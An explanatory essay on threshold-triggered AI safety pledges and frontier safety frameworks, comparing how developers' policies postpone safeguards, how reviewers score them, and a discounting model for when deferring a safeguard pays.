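# Postponing AI safeguards until a threshold is reached: the pledges and the economics of delayed regulation

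## What is postponed, and until when

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI models have promised to strengthen their safeguards once their models can do certain dangerous things, such as guiding someone through making a weapon. Their published policies name these abilities and list the protections required when a model acquires them. Until then, the company may leave those protections out. Legislatures do something similar when they pass a law that imposes duties on AI companies from a later date.

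A threshold-triggered pledge is a developer's promise to adopt a safeguard once a stated condition (the trigger) is met, and not before. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as security for its weights, filters against misuse, monitoring, or a halt in training. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy tying safeguards to the danger of its models, although companies give these policies various titles. Deferral means adopting a safeguard, or a legal duty, later than one could.

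The case for postponing strong safeguards is that they cost money, slow down releases and get in the way of some harmless uses, and bring little benefit when a model can't do anything dangerous. But a model may become dangerous before its safeguards are in place. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

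### Five dates

In a primer published in September 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant expertise. The safeguards are required once a model can advise this novice so well that an attempt to make and release a catastrophic weapon would have a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. A developer that takes the pledge may offer such a model only in ways that make a determined user reliably fail to get the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If the developer cannot yet do both, it should not release the model or even keep it.

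Whether the pledge protects anyone depends on the order of five dates: when the developer makes the pledge, when a model in training crosses the threshold (possibly unnoticed), when tests detect the new ability, when the safeguard starts working, and when harm first becomes possible. Harm becomes possible once an outsider can reach the unguarded model, even before any attack, because advice cannot be taken back once given. Deferral is harmless if the safeguard works before then, however long after the pledge that is.

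Some invented figures show how the order can go wrong.

| Date | What happens | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The developer promises a filter against weapons advice | 0 |
| Crossing | A model in training becomes able to guide a novice | 20 |
| Detection | Tests reveal the ability, and work on the filter begins | 22 |
| First possible harm | The planned release puts the model within reach of the public | 24 |
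| Working safeguard | The filter holds against determined users | 31 |

The filter's lead time, the time from the decision to build it until it works, is nine months. Unless the developer holds back the release, the public has an unguarded model for seven months. To have the filter ready by month 24, the developer would have had to start in month 15, five months before any model could do anything dangerous.

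Theft makes the schedule tighter because a thief does not have to wait for a release. Stolen weights can cause harm as soon as the model crosses the threshold, in month 20, so work on security with the same lead time has to start by month 11. Anthropic (2023) allowed for this in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy sorted models into "AI safety levels" and assigned level 3 to those that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of replicating themselves. Anthropic promised to have the level 3 security measures in place before training such a model, and the measures against misuse in place before deploying one.

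A developer can also gain time with a safety buffer, the margin by which it sets the trigger below the level it thinks dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and promised to test after every fourfold increase. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, put the growth of available computing power at eightfold a year. At that pace, a sixfold increase takes a little over ten months and a fourfold increase takes eight. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test, the next fourfold test catches it eight months later, and little more than two months remain before it reaches the level thought dangerous. Effective compute grows faster than raw computing power, so both periods would be shorter. But Anthropic also promised tests every three months,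 mainly to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools, and these might detect sooner that a model has passed the trigger.

Two months is a short time to build anything difficult, and Anthropic did not assume it would be enough. If a test gave a warning before the security measures were ready, the company would pause training. A pause delays the earliest possible harm until the safeguard is ready, so a safeguard can be late without harm resulting. The developer, however, goes months without a new product.

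It is rarely as easy to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold as the table makes it look. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The companies added these safeguards before anyone had shown that the models had crossed a threshold.

### Where the form came from

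METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, when it was still ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic adopted the first company policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policy took effect on the 19th, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano with the framework. Anthropic modeled its AI levels on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous pathogens. It acknowledged that the pathogens in the highest biosafety levels exist, whereas nobody had yet built the models in the higher AI levels. The company therefore postponed the content of some promises as well as the safeguards, defining level 3 and promising to define level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model.

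OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere agreed to publish frameworks that state when severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 2024).

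Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea and urged companies to adopt it, used the term "if-then commitments", which he credited to another paper. His main argument in the Carnegie Endowment primer is that people who disagree about whether to install expensive safeguards today may well agree on what a company should do if a model able to guide a novice to a weapon appears. Some of them think such a model could appear at any moment, while others think it will take a very long time, if it happens at all.

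Suppose safeguards cost $100 million, and an alarmed adviser puts the chance of crossing the threshold within two years at 50 percent, while a sceptic puts it at 2 percent. If the company installs the safeguards at once, it spends $100 million, and the sceptic thinks nearly all of it is wasted. If it instead pledges to install them only when the threshold is crossed, the sceptic expects it to spend $2 million plus the cost of testing. The alarmed adviser expects it to spend $50 million, and gets the protection in just the cases that caused the alarm. Both can therefore support the pledge without agreeing on the odds.

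The bargain works less well when a safeguard takes a long time to build. Someone must then spend the money before the threshold is crossed, based on a forecast, which reopens the dispute about timing. Limiting the pledges to safeguards that are quick to build doesn't solve the problem. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, points out that cheap and quick measures need no such pledge, since a company can adopt them as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible. Pledges are for safeguards that are hard to build, such as refusals that no clever wording can get round and security that defeats a determined thief. These are also the safeguards that are riskiest to begin only at the trigger. Amodei said in November 2023 that Anthropic's security and testing teams had already had to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for level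 3. A developer can therefore often safely postpone using a safeguard, but much less often the work on it.

For a threat to justify a pledge, Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. He held that a safeguard should in principle prevent more expected damage than it costs, counting delayed benefits of AI as a cost. A safeguard that lowers the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth up to $1 billion. He conceded that such pledges suit some risks badly, especially those that build up through many small incidents, and that people who think the danger is huge and imminent are unlikely to find any such pledge cautious enough.

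### What can serve as a trigger

A model's ability to advise a novice on weapons is an example of a capability threshold, a trigger defined by what a model can do. Such thresholds follow the danger directly, which is the reason to prefer them. Amodei observed that AI's general improvement is predictable but that the point at which a model gains a specific skill is not, which is a reason not to set a date in advance. Their weakness is that someone has to measure the skill.

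A compute threshold, stated as the number of operations used to train a model, is far easier to check. Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about both kinds in the autumn of 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports that the experts disagreed about what role compute should play. Some liked a number that outsiders can verify, while others thought that companies could game it and that it would soon be out of date. They widely agreed that compute alone should not be used to judge whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. The trigger could also be stated as a probability and severity of harm, which is what really matters, but reliable methods for estimating that risk do not yet exist.

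Crossing a threshold does not always trigger a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, writes in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that thresholds show when risks warrant "deeper inspection" and only "in some cases" heightened safeguards. A developer can therefore fulfill a pledge worded this way by running more tests.

Other triggers depend little or not at all on what a model can do. The simplest is a calendar date, which requires no model testing. The Seoul signatories were to publish their frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025, but the deadline did not ensure that all of them would. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, still names four of the original 16 signatories (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) among those without a published framework.

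Company size can also be the threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a framework. A small firm with an equally dangerous model would be exempt from that particular duty until it grew large enough.

Rivals' conduct usually releases a developer from its promise rather than triggering safeguards. Karnofsky suggested in the Carnegie Endowment primer that early voluntary pledges could contain an "escape clause" that applies if a competitor outside the pledge comes close to building more capable models. Anthropic had written a narrower exception in 2023, saying it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments.

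Finally, a duty can wait until standards or tools are ready. Karnofsky expected regulation to follow once testing and safeguards had matured enough for formal standards, which he thought imaginable within about two years. A legislature could also write the wait into the law itself, for instance with an automatability trigger, which brings a law into force only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Because this condition depends on how easily companies can comply, it could stay unmet long after the danger had arrived.

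A postponed law differs from a developer's pledge in who controls the trigger. The developer chooses its own threshold, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy. Experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, so as to stay below a threshold. A legislature sets the date for every company within the law's scope, and a company can lobby for a later date but cannot move it on its own. However, a fixed date does not depend on what the models can do, so it may fall a year before or after they cross the threshold. The California law combines the two forms, since the developer still writes the thresholds but has a legal duty to comply with its own framework. Amodei had described policies like Anthropic's as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

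### Money and danger over time

Present value is what a future cost or benefit is worth today after discounting, and it helps to compare what deferral saves with what it risks. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later costs and benefits count for less. At a rate of 5 percent, a safeguard that costs $10 million in two years has a present value of about $9.07 million, so a developer that delays the expense until then saves about $930,000 in today's money.

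The other is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a harm occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month during the seven months in the table when the public could use the unguarded model, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for all seven months is 0.99^7, or about 93.2 percent, which leaves a 6.8 percent chance that it occurs. Before month 24, the hazard rate from public use of this model was zero, so deferring the filter saved money without adding any risk from public use.

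A developer usually knows fairly well how much it saves by postponing a safeguard. It knows very little about the hazard rate, and may not even know the month in which that rate rose above zero. Given this uncertainty, when is it good enough to add the safeguard later?

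## What the pledges say and how reviewers score them

The safety of postponing a safeguard depends partly on what the developer has promised to add and what would trigger the work. Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025, when METR compared them element by element. All twelve promise measures against the misuse of a released model and eleven promise security for the model weights, but only nine name capability thresholds. Nine state when they would hold back a release and eight state when they would halt development, while Cohere states neither.

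### How much the texts postpone

METR also drafted the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blank template for companies whose models trail the best ones. It divides a company's duties into two sets. The "pre-frontier measures" apply from the first day. The company runs cheap benchmark tests on its most advanced models, publishes the scores with each release, forecasts how much more training would carry a model past the limits, and consults an outside auditor every three to six months. The "frontier measures" start when a model reaches any of the listed benchmark scores, or when the company specially trains a model on chemical or biological data.

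The frontier measures include the thorough tests for dangerous abilities, so the company postpones those tests along with the protections. If the tests can't rule out that a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, the company needs security that would stop most cybercriminals and insiders. Before release, it also needs filters robust enough to deny malicious users any meaningful help. For a model that could automate AI research, the security must withstand state hackers' top operations. For cyberattacks, the template calls only for a study, after which the company would "consider adopting requirements". If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier development until it can.

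METR left the benchmark scores blank for each company to fill in, and the score a company chooses determines how early it has to act. One suggested test, ProtocolQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. Human experts score 79 percent on it, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, scored 57.4 percent using the majority answer from 32 attempts. A company that chooses 45 percent starts the frontier measures while its models are still far worse than an expert, while one that chooses 75 percent starts them when a model is nearly as good as an expert. METR's draft wording calls for a score well below those of both experts and the reference models.

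Waiting makes sense for such a company while stronger models are already on the market, since a weaker one adds little to the danger. But it may soon catch up. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks after training that cost $5.576 million. At such prices, a small firm could go from cheap tests to the full set of duties with a single new model. The forecasts in METR's template therefore matter because they are the company's only warning before the expensive duties begin.

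Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, similarly postponed its testing. Its policy names four dangers (cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that replicate themselves, and help with biological weapons) and describes an illustrative capability level for each. Magic promises to develop detailed tests for these dangers before deploying "frontier coding models". According to METR, Magic relies on benchmark scores much more heavily than most developers. Coding skill is a sensible warning sign for cyberattacks and automated research, but a poor guide to whether a model could help someone grow a virus.

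The larger developers already test their models for dangerous abilities but mainly postpone the safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) assessed all twelve texts against a long list of criteria, revising a study they first published in December 2025. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. The table combines their findings with METR's quotations and covers the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

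| Developer | Trigger | Promised safeguard | Already specified? | Who decides | If it isn't ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help for a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Critical": help for an expert in creating a highly dangerous new one | High: protection against misuse before release, security during development. Critical: safeguards during development as well | High: security in detail, misuse measures only as possibilities. Critical: security not described | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse the decision | No release at High, no further development at Critical |
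| Google DeepMind | A "Critical Capability Level", such as help with weapons that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security and measures against misuse | Recommended security levels, and misuse measures that the company "may include" | An "appropriate governance function" | Conditions for halting release and development, but no clear, binding commitment |
| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to catastrophe | Access for a few experts only; at lower levels, measures that bring the risk down to "moderate" | Access limits yes; "moderate" has no definition | A leadership team | Development stops |
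| xAI | Benchmark thresholds that the company "may utilize" | Refusals, monitoring and "appropriate" security | A list of measures with no link to capability levels, and no detail on security | Unclear | The company "may" shut the system down temporarily |

Developers tend to describe their safeguards in most detail for the less dangerous models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, describes security measures in detail for the High level but not for the Critical level, where they are missing. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, defines release safeguards for the first three of its danger levels but not for the fourth. Leaving the details open lets a developer use better methods that may turn up before it needs them, but the developer cannot estimate the lead time of a safeguard it has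 not chosen. In the invented schedule in the first section, a developer that needed four more months to decide what to build would have to begin by month 11 instead of month 15.

Meta's trigger also depends on what other companies have released. If a rival's model can already guide the same attack, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it, so the trigger need not apply even though the model is just as dangerous. OpenAI measures how much a novice gains in biology and chemistry compared with the tools available in 2021, so that trigger does not change as rivals improve. But OpenAI allows itself to judge whether its safeguards are adequate partly by what competitors do, and Google DeepMind added a similar allowance in version 3.0 of its framework. The Frontier Model Forum has defended this kind of flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when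 its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues, however, point out that when one company lowers its standard, it also lowers the standard by which the others judge themselves.

Some triggers have become vaguer over time. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces the three internal councils that version 2.0 named to review decisions with the unnamed governance function in the table. xAI's draft of February 2025 said the company would take certain actions, including telling law enforcement immediately about certain dangers. The final version of August 2025 says it "may" do so, and drops the draft's specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public text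 while tightening its practice, but neither company published reasons for its changes that would let an outsider tell whether this happened.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document for Californian and European law that called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. By August it was rewriting the framework again because its model Astra was nearing the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges the safeguards by stage of development: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when employees use a model, and protection against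 misuse when the public does. A stage of development is an easier trigger to apply than a capability threshold because a company always knows when it is about to release something.

### Two sets of marks

Stelling and colleagues derived their 65 criteria from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard) and gave written reasons. One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored the fourth, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that a company "may consider" something. The four groups count equally, so Anthropic's overall score of 34 percent is the average of its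 group scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent. That was the highest overall score, but Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that was scored. Cohere had the lowest score, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

Several of the lowest-scoring items bear directly on postponement. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of danger they had not already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. A pledge triggered by a threshold does not protect against dangers that have no threshold. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. For measures against models that escape human control, the median was 6 percent, and the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. None scored above 10 percent on setting a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a rule that fewer than 1 percent of attempts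 to bypass them may succeed. Without such a standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has kept its promise, even if it installs the promised filter on time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, makes the same criticism. It praises the new structure but finds that the passages on safeguards give no level of assurance, which the commentator considers "not much of a commitment".

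The scores are low partly because, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, they compared a young industry with ones that have had decades to learn. Comparing the companies with one another avoids this problem. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best answers would score 75 percent and the median company scores 20. In risk analysis the figures are 39 and 17 percent, possibly because nobody has yet worked out good methods. A company can plausibly say the science isn't ready when it postpones setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk, but not when it postpones appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor, which banks and nuclear operators have long had.

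The second set of marks comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. Unlike Stelling and colleagues, the experts considered research, test results and public conduct as well as frameworks.

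| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two reviews agree on who leads but rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's text describes threats and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. The institute's panel put Google DeepMind ahead, both overall and on frameworks. All five companies in the table had published or updated fuller frameworks in the months before the panel graded them, as American and European legal deadlines approached. The panel still found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds,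 independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own when nearing a danger threshold, in some cases making the pause depend on competitors. It advised OpenAI to stop company leaders from overriding the internal safety group.

Mistral, the French developer that came last, argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalizes open models. Mistral publishes its weights, so its business customers decide how to adapt a model and can build in the controls they need. It added that a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe is itself a risk. The objection about open models has some force against a review that gives credit for controls the developer runs itself. However, malicious users who download the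 weights can also adapt the model as they choose, and a company that releases open weights can still publish the thresholds at which it would stop releasing them, as Mistral promised in Seoul to do.

Axios raised a different concern, that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who are already worried about advanced AI. That could lower every company's grade, though it wouldn't obviously change their ranking. Missing answers could change the ranking, because Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not complete the survey and the panel had to judge them from what they had published. Stelling and colleagues disclose a possible bias in their own study, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent.

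A high score for a company's written pledges is weak evidence that it behaves well. Stelling and colleagues could check whether a company describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining its capability thresholds clearly, yet set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also break its word. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. A company with careful internal procedures could also score poorly because it writes little about them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading in capabilities. Smaller companies may have better practices on those points. They may also find it easy to promise things they don't expect to have to do soon.

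The text of a pledge determines what outsiders can hold a company to. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The wording therefore has legal weight, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to make it vague. For example, a company whose framework says it "may" shut down a dangerous system does not violate that framework by leaving the system running.

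### Who has to prove what

In the passage METR quotes, Amazon promises to apply safeguards to a model "when evaluations demonstrate" that it has crossed a threshold. Taken literally, this leaves a model without the extra safeguards whenever the tests are inconclusive. Critics object that such policies presume a model safe until someone shows it to be dangerous. Pistillo, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, says the frameworks rest on an unstated "inability argument" that the models are safe because they cannot do what the thresholds describe. If so, developers should have to defend that argument with evidence. Other industries mostly learned from accidents, as Stelling and colleagues observe, but some of the accidents that worry AI researchers would leave no chance to learn.

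The objection applies to some pledges more than others. Under METR's template, a company presumes a model safe as long as its scores on easy-to-run benchmarks stay low. Above the general threshold, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which must install the safeguards or halt unless it can rule out the dangerous ability. To rule it out, the company has to show that the model fails at a task the ability would require, even after further training and with the best available tools. The companies that added safeguards after inconclusive tests in 2025 had in effect already accepted that burden.

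How much the burden of proof matters depends on the costs. Suppose an unguarded model with the dangerous ability has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and a $100 million safeguard would reliably prevent it. The expected damage from a model that certainly has the ability is $1 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying once the chance that the model has the ability exceeds 10 percent. A developer that waits until it is 95 percent sure before installing the safeguard risks an expected net loss of up to about $850 million. A developer that installs the safeguard unless the chance is below 1 percent will sometimes buy it needlessly, but its expected net loss is at most about $90 million.

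So with these figures, the developer should have to show that the model is safe. If the safeguard cost $900 million, the break-even chance would be 90 percent, and it would be reasonable to wait for something close to proof of danger. The case for presuming safety is therefore strongest when safeguards are very expensive or the possible harm is modest, and it is weak for the catastrophes these frameworks are meant to prevent.

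Pistillo proposes two changes. The first is to replace distant thresholds with precursor capabilities, which are smaller skills that a model needs in order to have the dangerous ability. A developer would commit to act when a model acquires one of these skills, and standards bodies would agree on a common list so that every company tests for the same things. This earlier trigger would give developers more time to build safeguards. In the invented schedule, a precursor that appeared by month 15 would have given the developer the nine months it needed to build the filter before the release in month 24.

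Pistillo also sets out the case against the proposal. Researchers may not understand AI capabilities well enough to break them into steps, experts may never agree on which steps matter, and new abilities may appear faster than anyone can update a list. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization typically takes about three years. It might be easier just to define more exactly a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance", which OpenAI used in its first framework. Pistillo proposes starting with the precursors on which experts already agree and working through the faster Frontier Model Forum before going to the formal bodies. That would help with the delay, but the list would still be incomplete. Better standards also wouldn't fix the timing of the trigger. A precursor is necessary for a dangerous ability but not sufficient, so a model may acquire one years before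 it is dangerous, and the developer then pays for the safeguard all that time. Or a single training run may produce both the precursor and the dangerous ability, in which case the earlier trigger gains no time.

The second proposal addresses the burden of proof directly by requiring safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular AI system in a particular setting is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer might argue that the model can't do the harm, or that controls would prevent the harm even if it could. Under Pistillo's scheme, a developer would have to make this case at set milestones, at least before developing the model further, before letting employees use it and before releasing it to the public. Ideally, the developer would commit not to proceed until the case succeeded. An inconclusive test would then count against release, whereas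 under Amazon's wording it counts in favor.

Nobody knows how to make an AI safety case as strong as those for aircraft or reactors. When Pistillo wrote in early 2025, no leading AI company had published a complete safety case. He cites a forecast that companies had less than a 20 percent chance of achieving high assurance and were unlikely to pause if they failed. If the forecast is right, a strict rule would stop development or, more probably, companies would ignore it. Pistillo therefore suggests phasing the rule in. Companies would first write safety cases and use them to improve their safeguards, and would later make going ahead depend on the outcome. This makes the proposal more practical but postpones the part that would shift the burden of proof.

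Defenders of the existing frameworks argue that a framework is partly a tool for learning. Companies are preparing for abilities that no model has yet shown, and a commitment that is too rigid can distort how they judge the risk, because an honest finding of danger would trigger costly measures that may no longer make sense. Stelling and colleagues accept that vague and changing promises may suit this purpose, but they find such promises much more troubling if the public or a regulator is supposed to rely on them. A company may use its framework to experiment, but it then has less claim to cite the framework as a reason why nobody else needs to set rules.

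Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, defend the threshold form as a way to prepare for emergencies and want Chinese regulators to make it mandatory. Chinese law divides emergency response into four phases, and they place these policies in the first two, prevention and monitoring. They compare the policies to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes. A developer would announce in advance which tests it will run, which results would count as crossing a threshold, and which security measures it would then impose. It would run the tests at set intervals to keep the authorities informed of the danger.

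This answers the charge that threshold policies merely wait for danger, provided that the developer has chosen the measures in advance. At the highest danger levels, the current texts often don't meet this condition. Under two of the models Zhang and colleagues describe, developers would start preparing sooner. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" set some way before its "red lines". A developer that approaches a yellow line adds protection and oversight before it goes on, and at a red line it may have to stop development or release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should define at least one level of danger that none of their models has reached and estimate when they will reach it. A developer with such an estimate can count back the months it needs to build the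 safeguard and start work then.

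## Discounting: what postponement saves and what it risks

Postponing a safeguard is worthwhile only if the hazard rate is below the level at which the expected harm during the delay equals what the developer saves by waiting.

### A rule for one safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs C to install today and nothing to run, and works as soon as the developer pays for it. If it has a long lead time, the developer has to order it that much earlier. The safeguard's price falls at a rate of g a year as methods improve, and the developer discounts later costs at a rate of r a year. If the developer buys after t years, the present value of the cost is C × e^(−(r + g)t), so the two rates matter only through their sum. In *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997) likewise found that changing the rate of technical progress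 in a climate model had the same effect as changing the discount rate. For a short delay, the developer saves about (r + g)C per year of waiting.

Now let h be the hazard rate, D the damage if the harm occurs, and q the share of the hazard that the safeguard removes. Going without the safeguard adds qhD a year in expected damage. A short delay therefore pays as long as

(r + g)C > qhD

and the developer should buy once the hazard rate reaches

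h* = (r + g)C / (qD).

In this invented example, a safeguard costs $100 million, its price falls by 30 percent a year, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the safeguard halves the probability of a $10 billion harm. Waiting saves $35 million a year. Each percentage point in the yearly hazard rate adds $50 million a year in expected damage that the safeguard would have prevented. The saving equals the expected damage at a hazard rate of 0.7 percent a year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

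| Assumption | Saving per year of delay | Hazard rate at which to buy |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $35 million | 0.7% a year |
| The price doesn't fall | $5 million | 0.1% |
| The discount rate is 15% | $45 million | 0.9% |
| The discount rate is 1% | $31 million | 0.62% |
| The damage is $100 billion | $35 million | 0.07% |
| The developer bears a tenth of the $10 billion | $35 million | 7% |

The falling price accounts for $30 million of the $35 million saved by waiting. If the price does not fall, the rule becomes the ordinary investment test, and the developer buys when the yearly damage prevented exceeds the yearly interest on the purchase price.

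The hazard rate at which the developer should buy the safeguard also falls over time. After two years the safeguard costs about $55 million, and the developer should buy it once the hazard rate reaches 0.38 percent. A developer whose policy still set the trigger at 0.7 percent would wait too long.

The rule assumes that the danger will persist or grow. If the developer plans to retire a model after a year and the safeguard works only for that model, the safeguard must prevent $100 million of expected damage in that year, which requires a hazard rate of 2 percent. The rule therefore suits a secure data centre, which protects successive models, better than it suits a filter trained for a single model.

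### Costs that recur every year

Many safeguards, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, cost money mainly while they are in use. If a safeguard costs k a year to run, a developer that leaves it off for a year saves k and never has to pay that year's bill. There is no payment to put off, so there is no interest to earn, and the discount rate drops out of the rule:

h* = k / (qD).

If monitoring has a running cost of $20 million a year and the other figures stay the same, the trigger is 0.4 percent, whether the discount rate is 1 percent or 15 percent. The developer only has to compare this year's cost with this year's danger, so an expected fall in price doesn't change the trigger either. If monitoring will cost half as much next year, the developer will get that lower price whether or not it pays for monitoring now.

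A safeguard with both an installation cost and a running cost has a trigger of (k + (r + g)C) / (qD). If installation costs $100 million and running it costs $20 million a year, the trigger is 1.1 percent, of which discounting at 5 percent contributes only 0.1 of a percentage point. Discounting by itself therefore justifies much less delay than people tend to suppose. A developer that wants to wait needs a better reason, such as a falling purchase price, a high running cost or a low hazard rate.

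### Which discount rate

A company could spend the money for a safeguard on other things, so it discounts at its cost of capital, the return its investors expect. This may be very high for a young firm in a risky industry. People who advise governments usually choose lower rates. Ha-Duong and colleagues used 3 and 5 percent a year, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) used about 1 percent. While prices are falling quickly, the choice of rate barely affects the trigger, which rises from 0.62 percent to 0.9 percent when the rate goes from 1 to 15 percent. If prices aren't falling, the trigger is proportional to the rate, so a company at 15 percent would accept three times the hazard that a government at 5 percent would.

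Part of a social discount rate reflects growth, since people who are richer later will miss a dollar less. The rest is pure time preference, or counting well-being for less only because it comes later. To separate the two, Tol (1998), in *The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement*, assumed that income grows 20 percent a decade and compared discount rates of 20 and 30 percent a decade. The 20 percent rate, which leaves no pure time preference, led to more action in the early decades.

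Over a delay of a few months, pure time preference barely changes what a developer saves. It can greatly change the damage, D, because a catastrophe also takes away benefits that people would have enjoyed decades later. A loss fifty years from now counts at about 60 percent of its full value at a rate of 1 percent a year, and at 23 percent at a rate of 3 percent. A high rate therefore favours delay by raising the saving and shrinking the damage, and for a very large catastrophe the effect on damage matters far more.

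### What a catastrophe is worth avoiding

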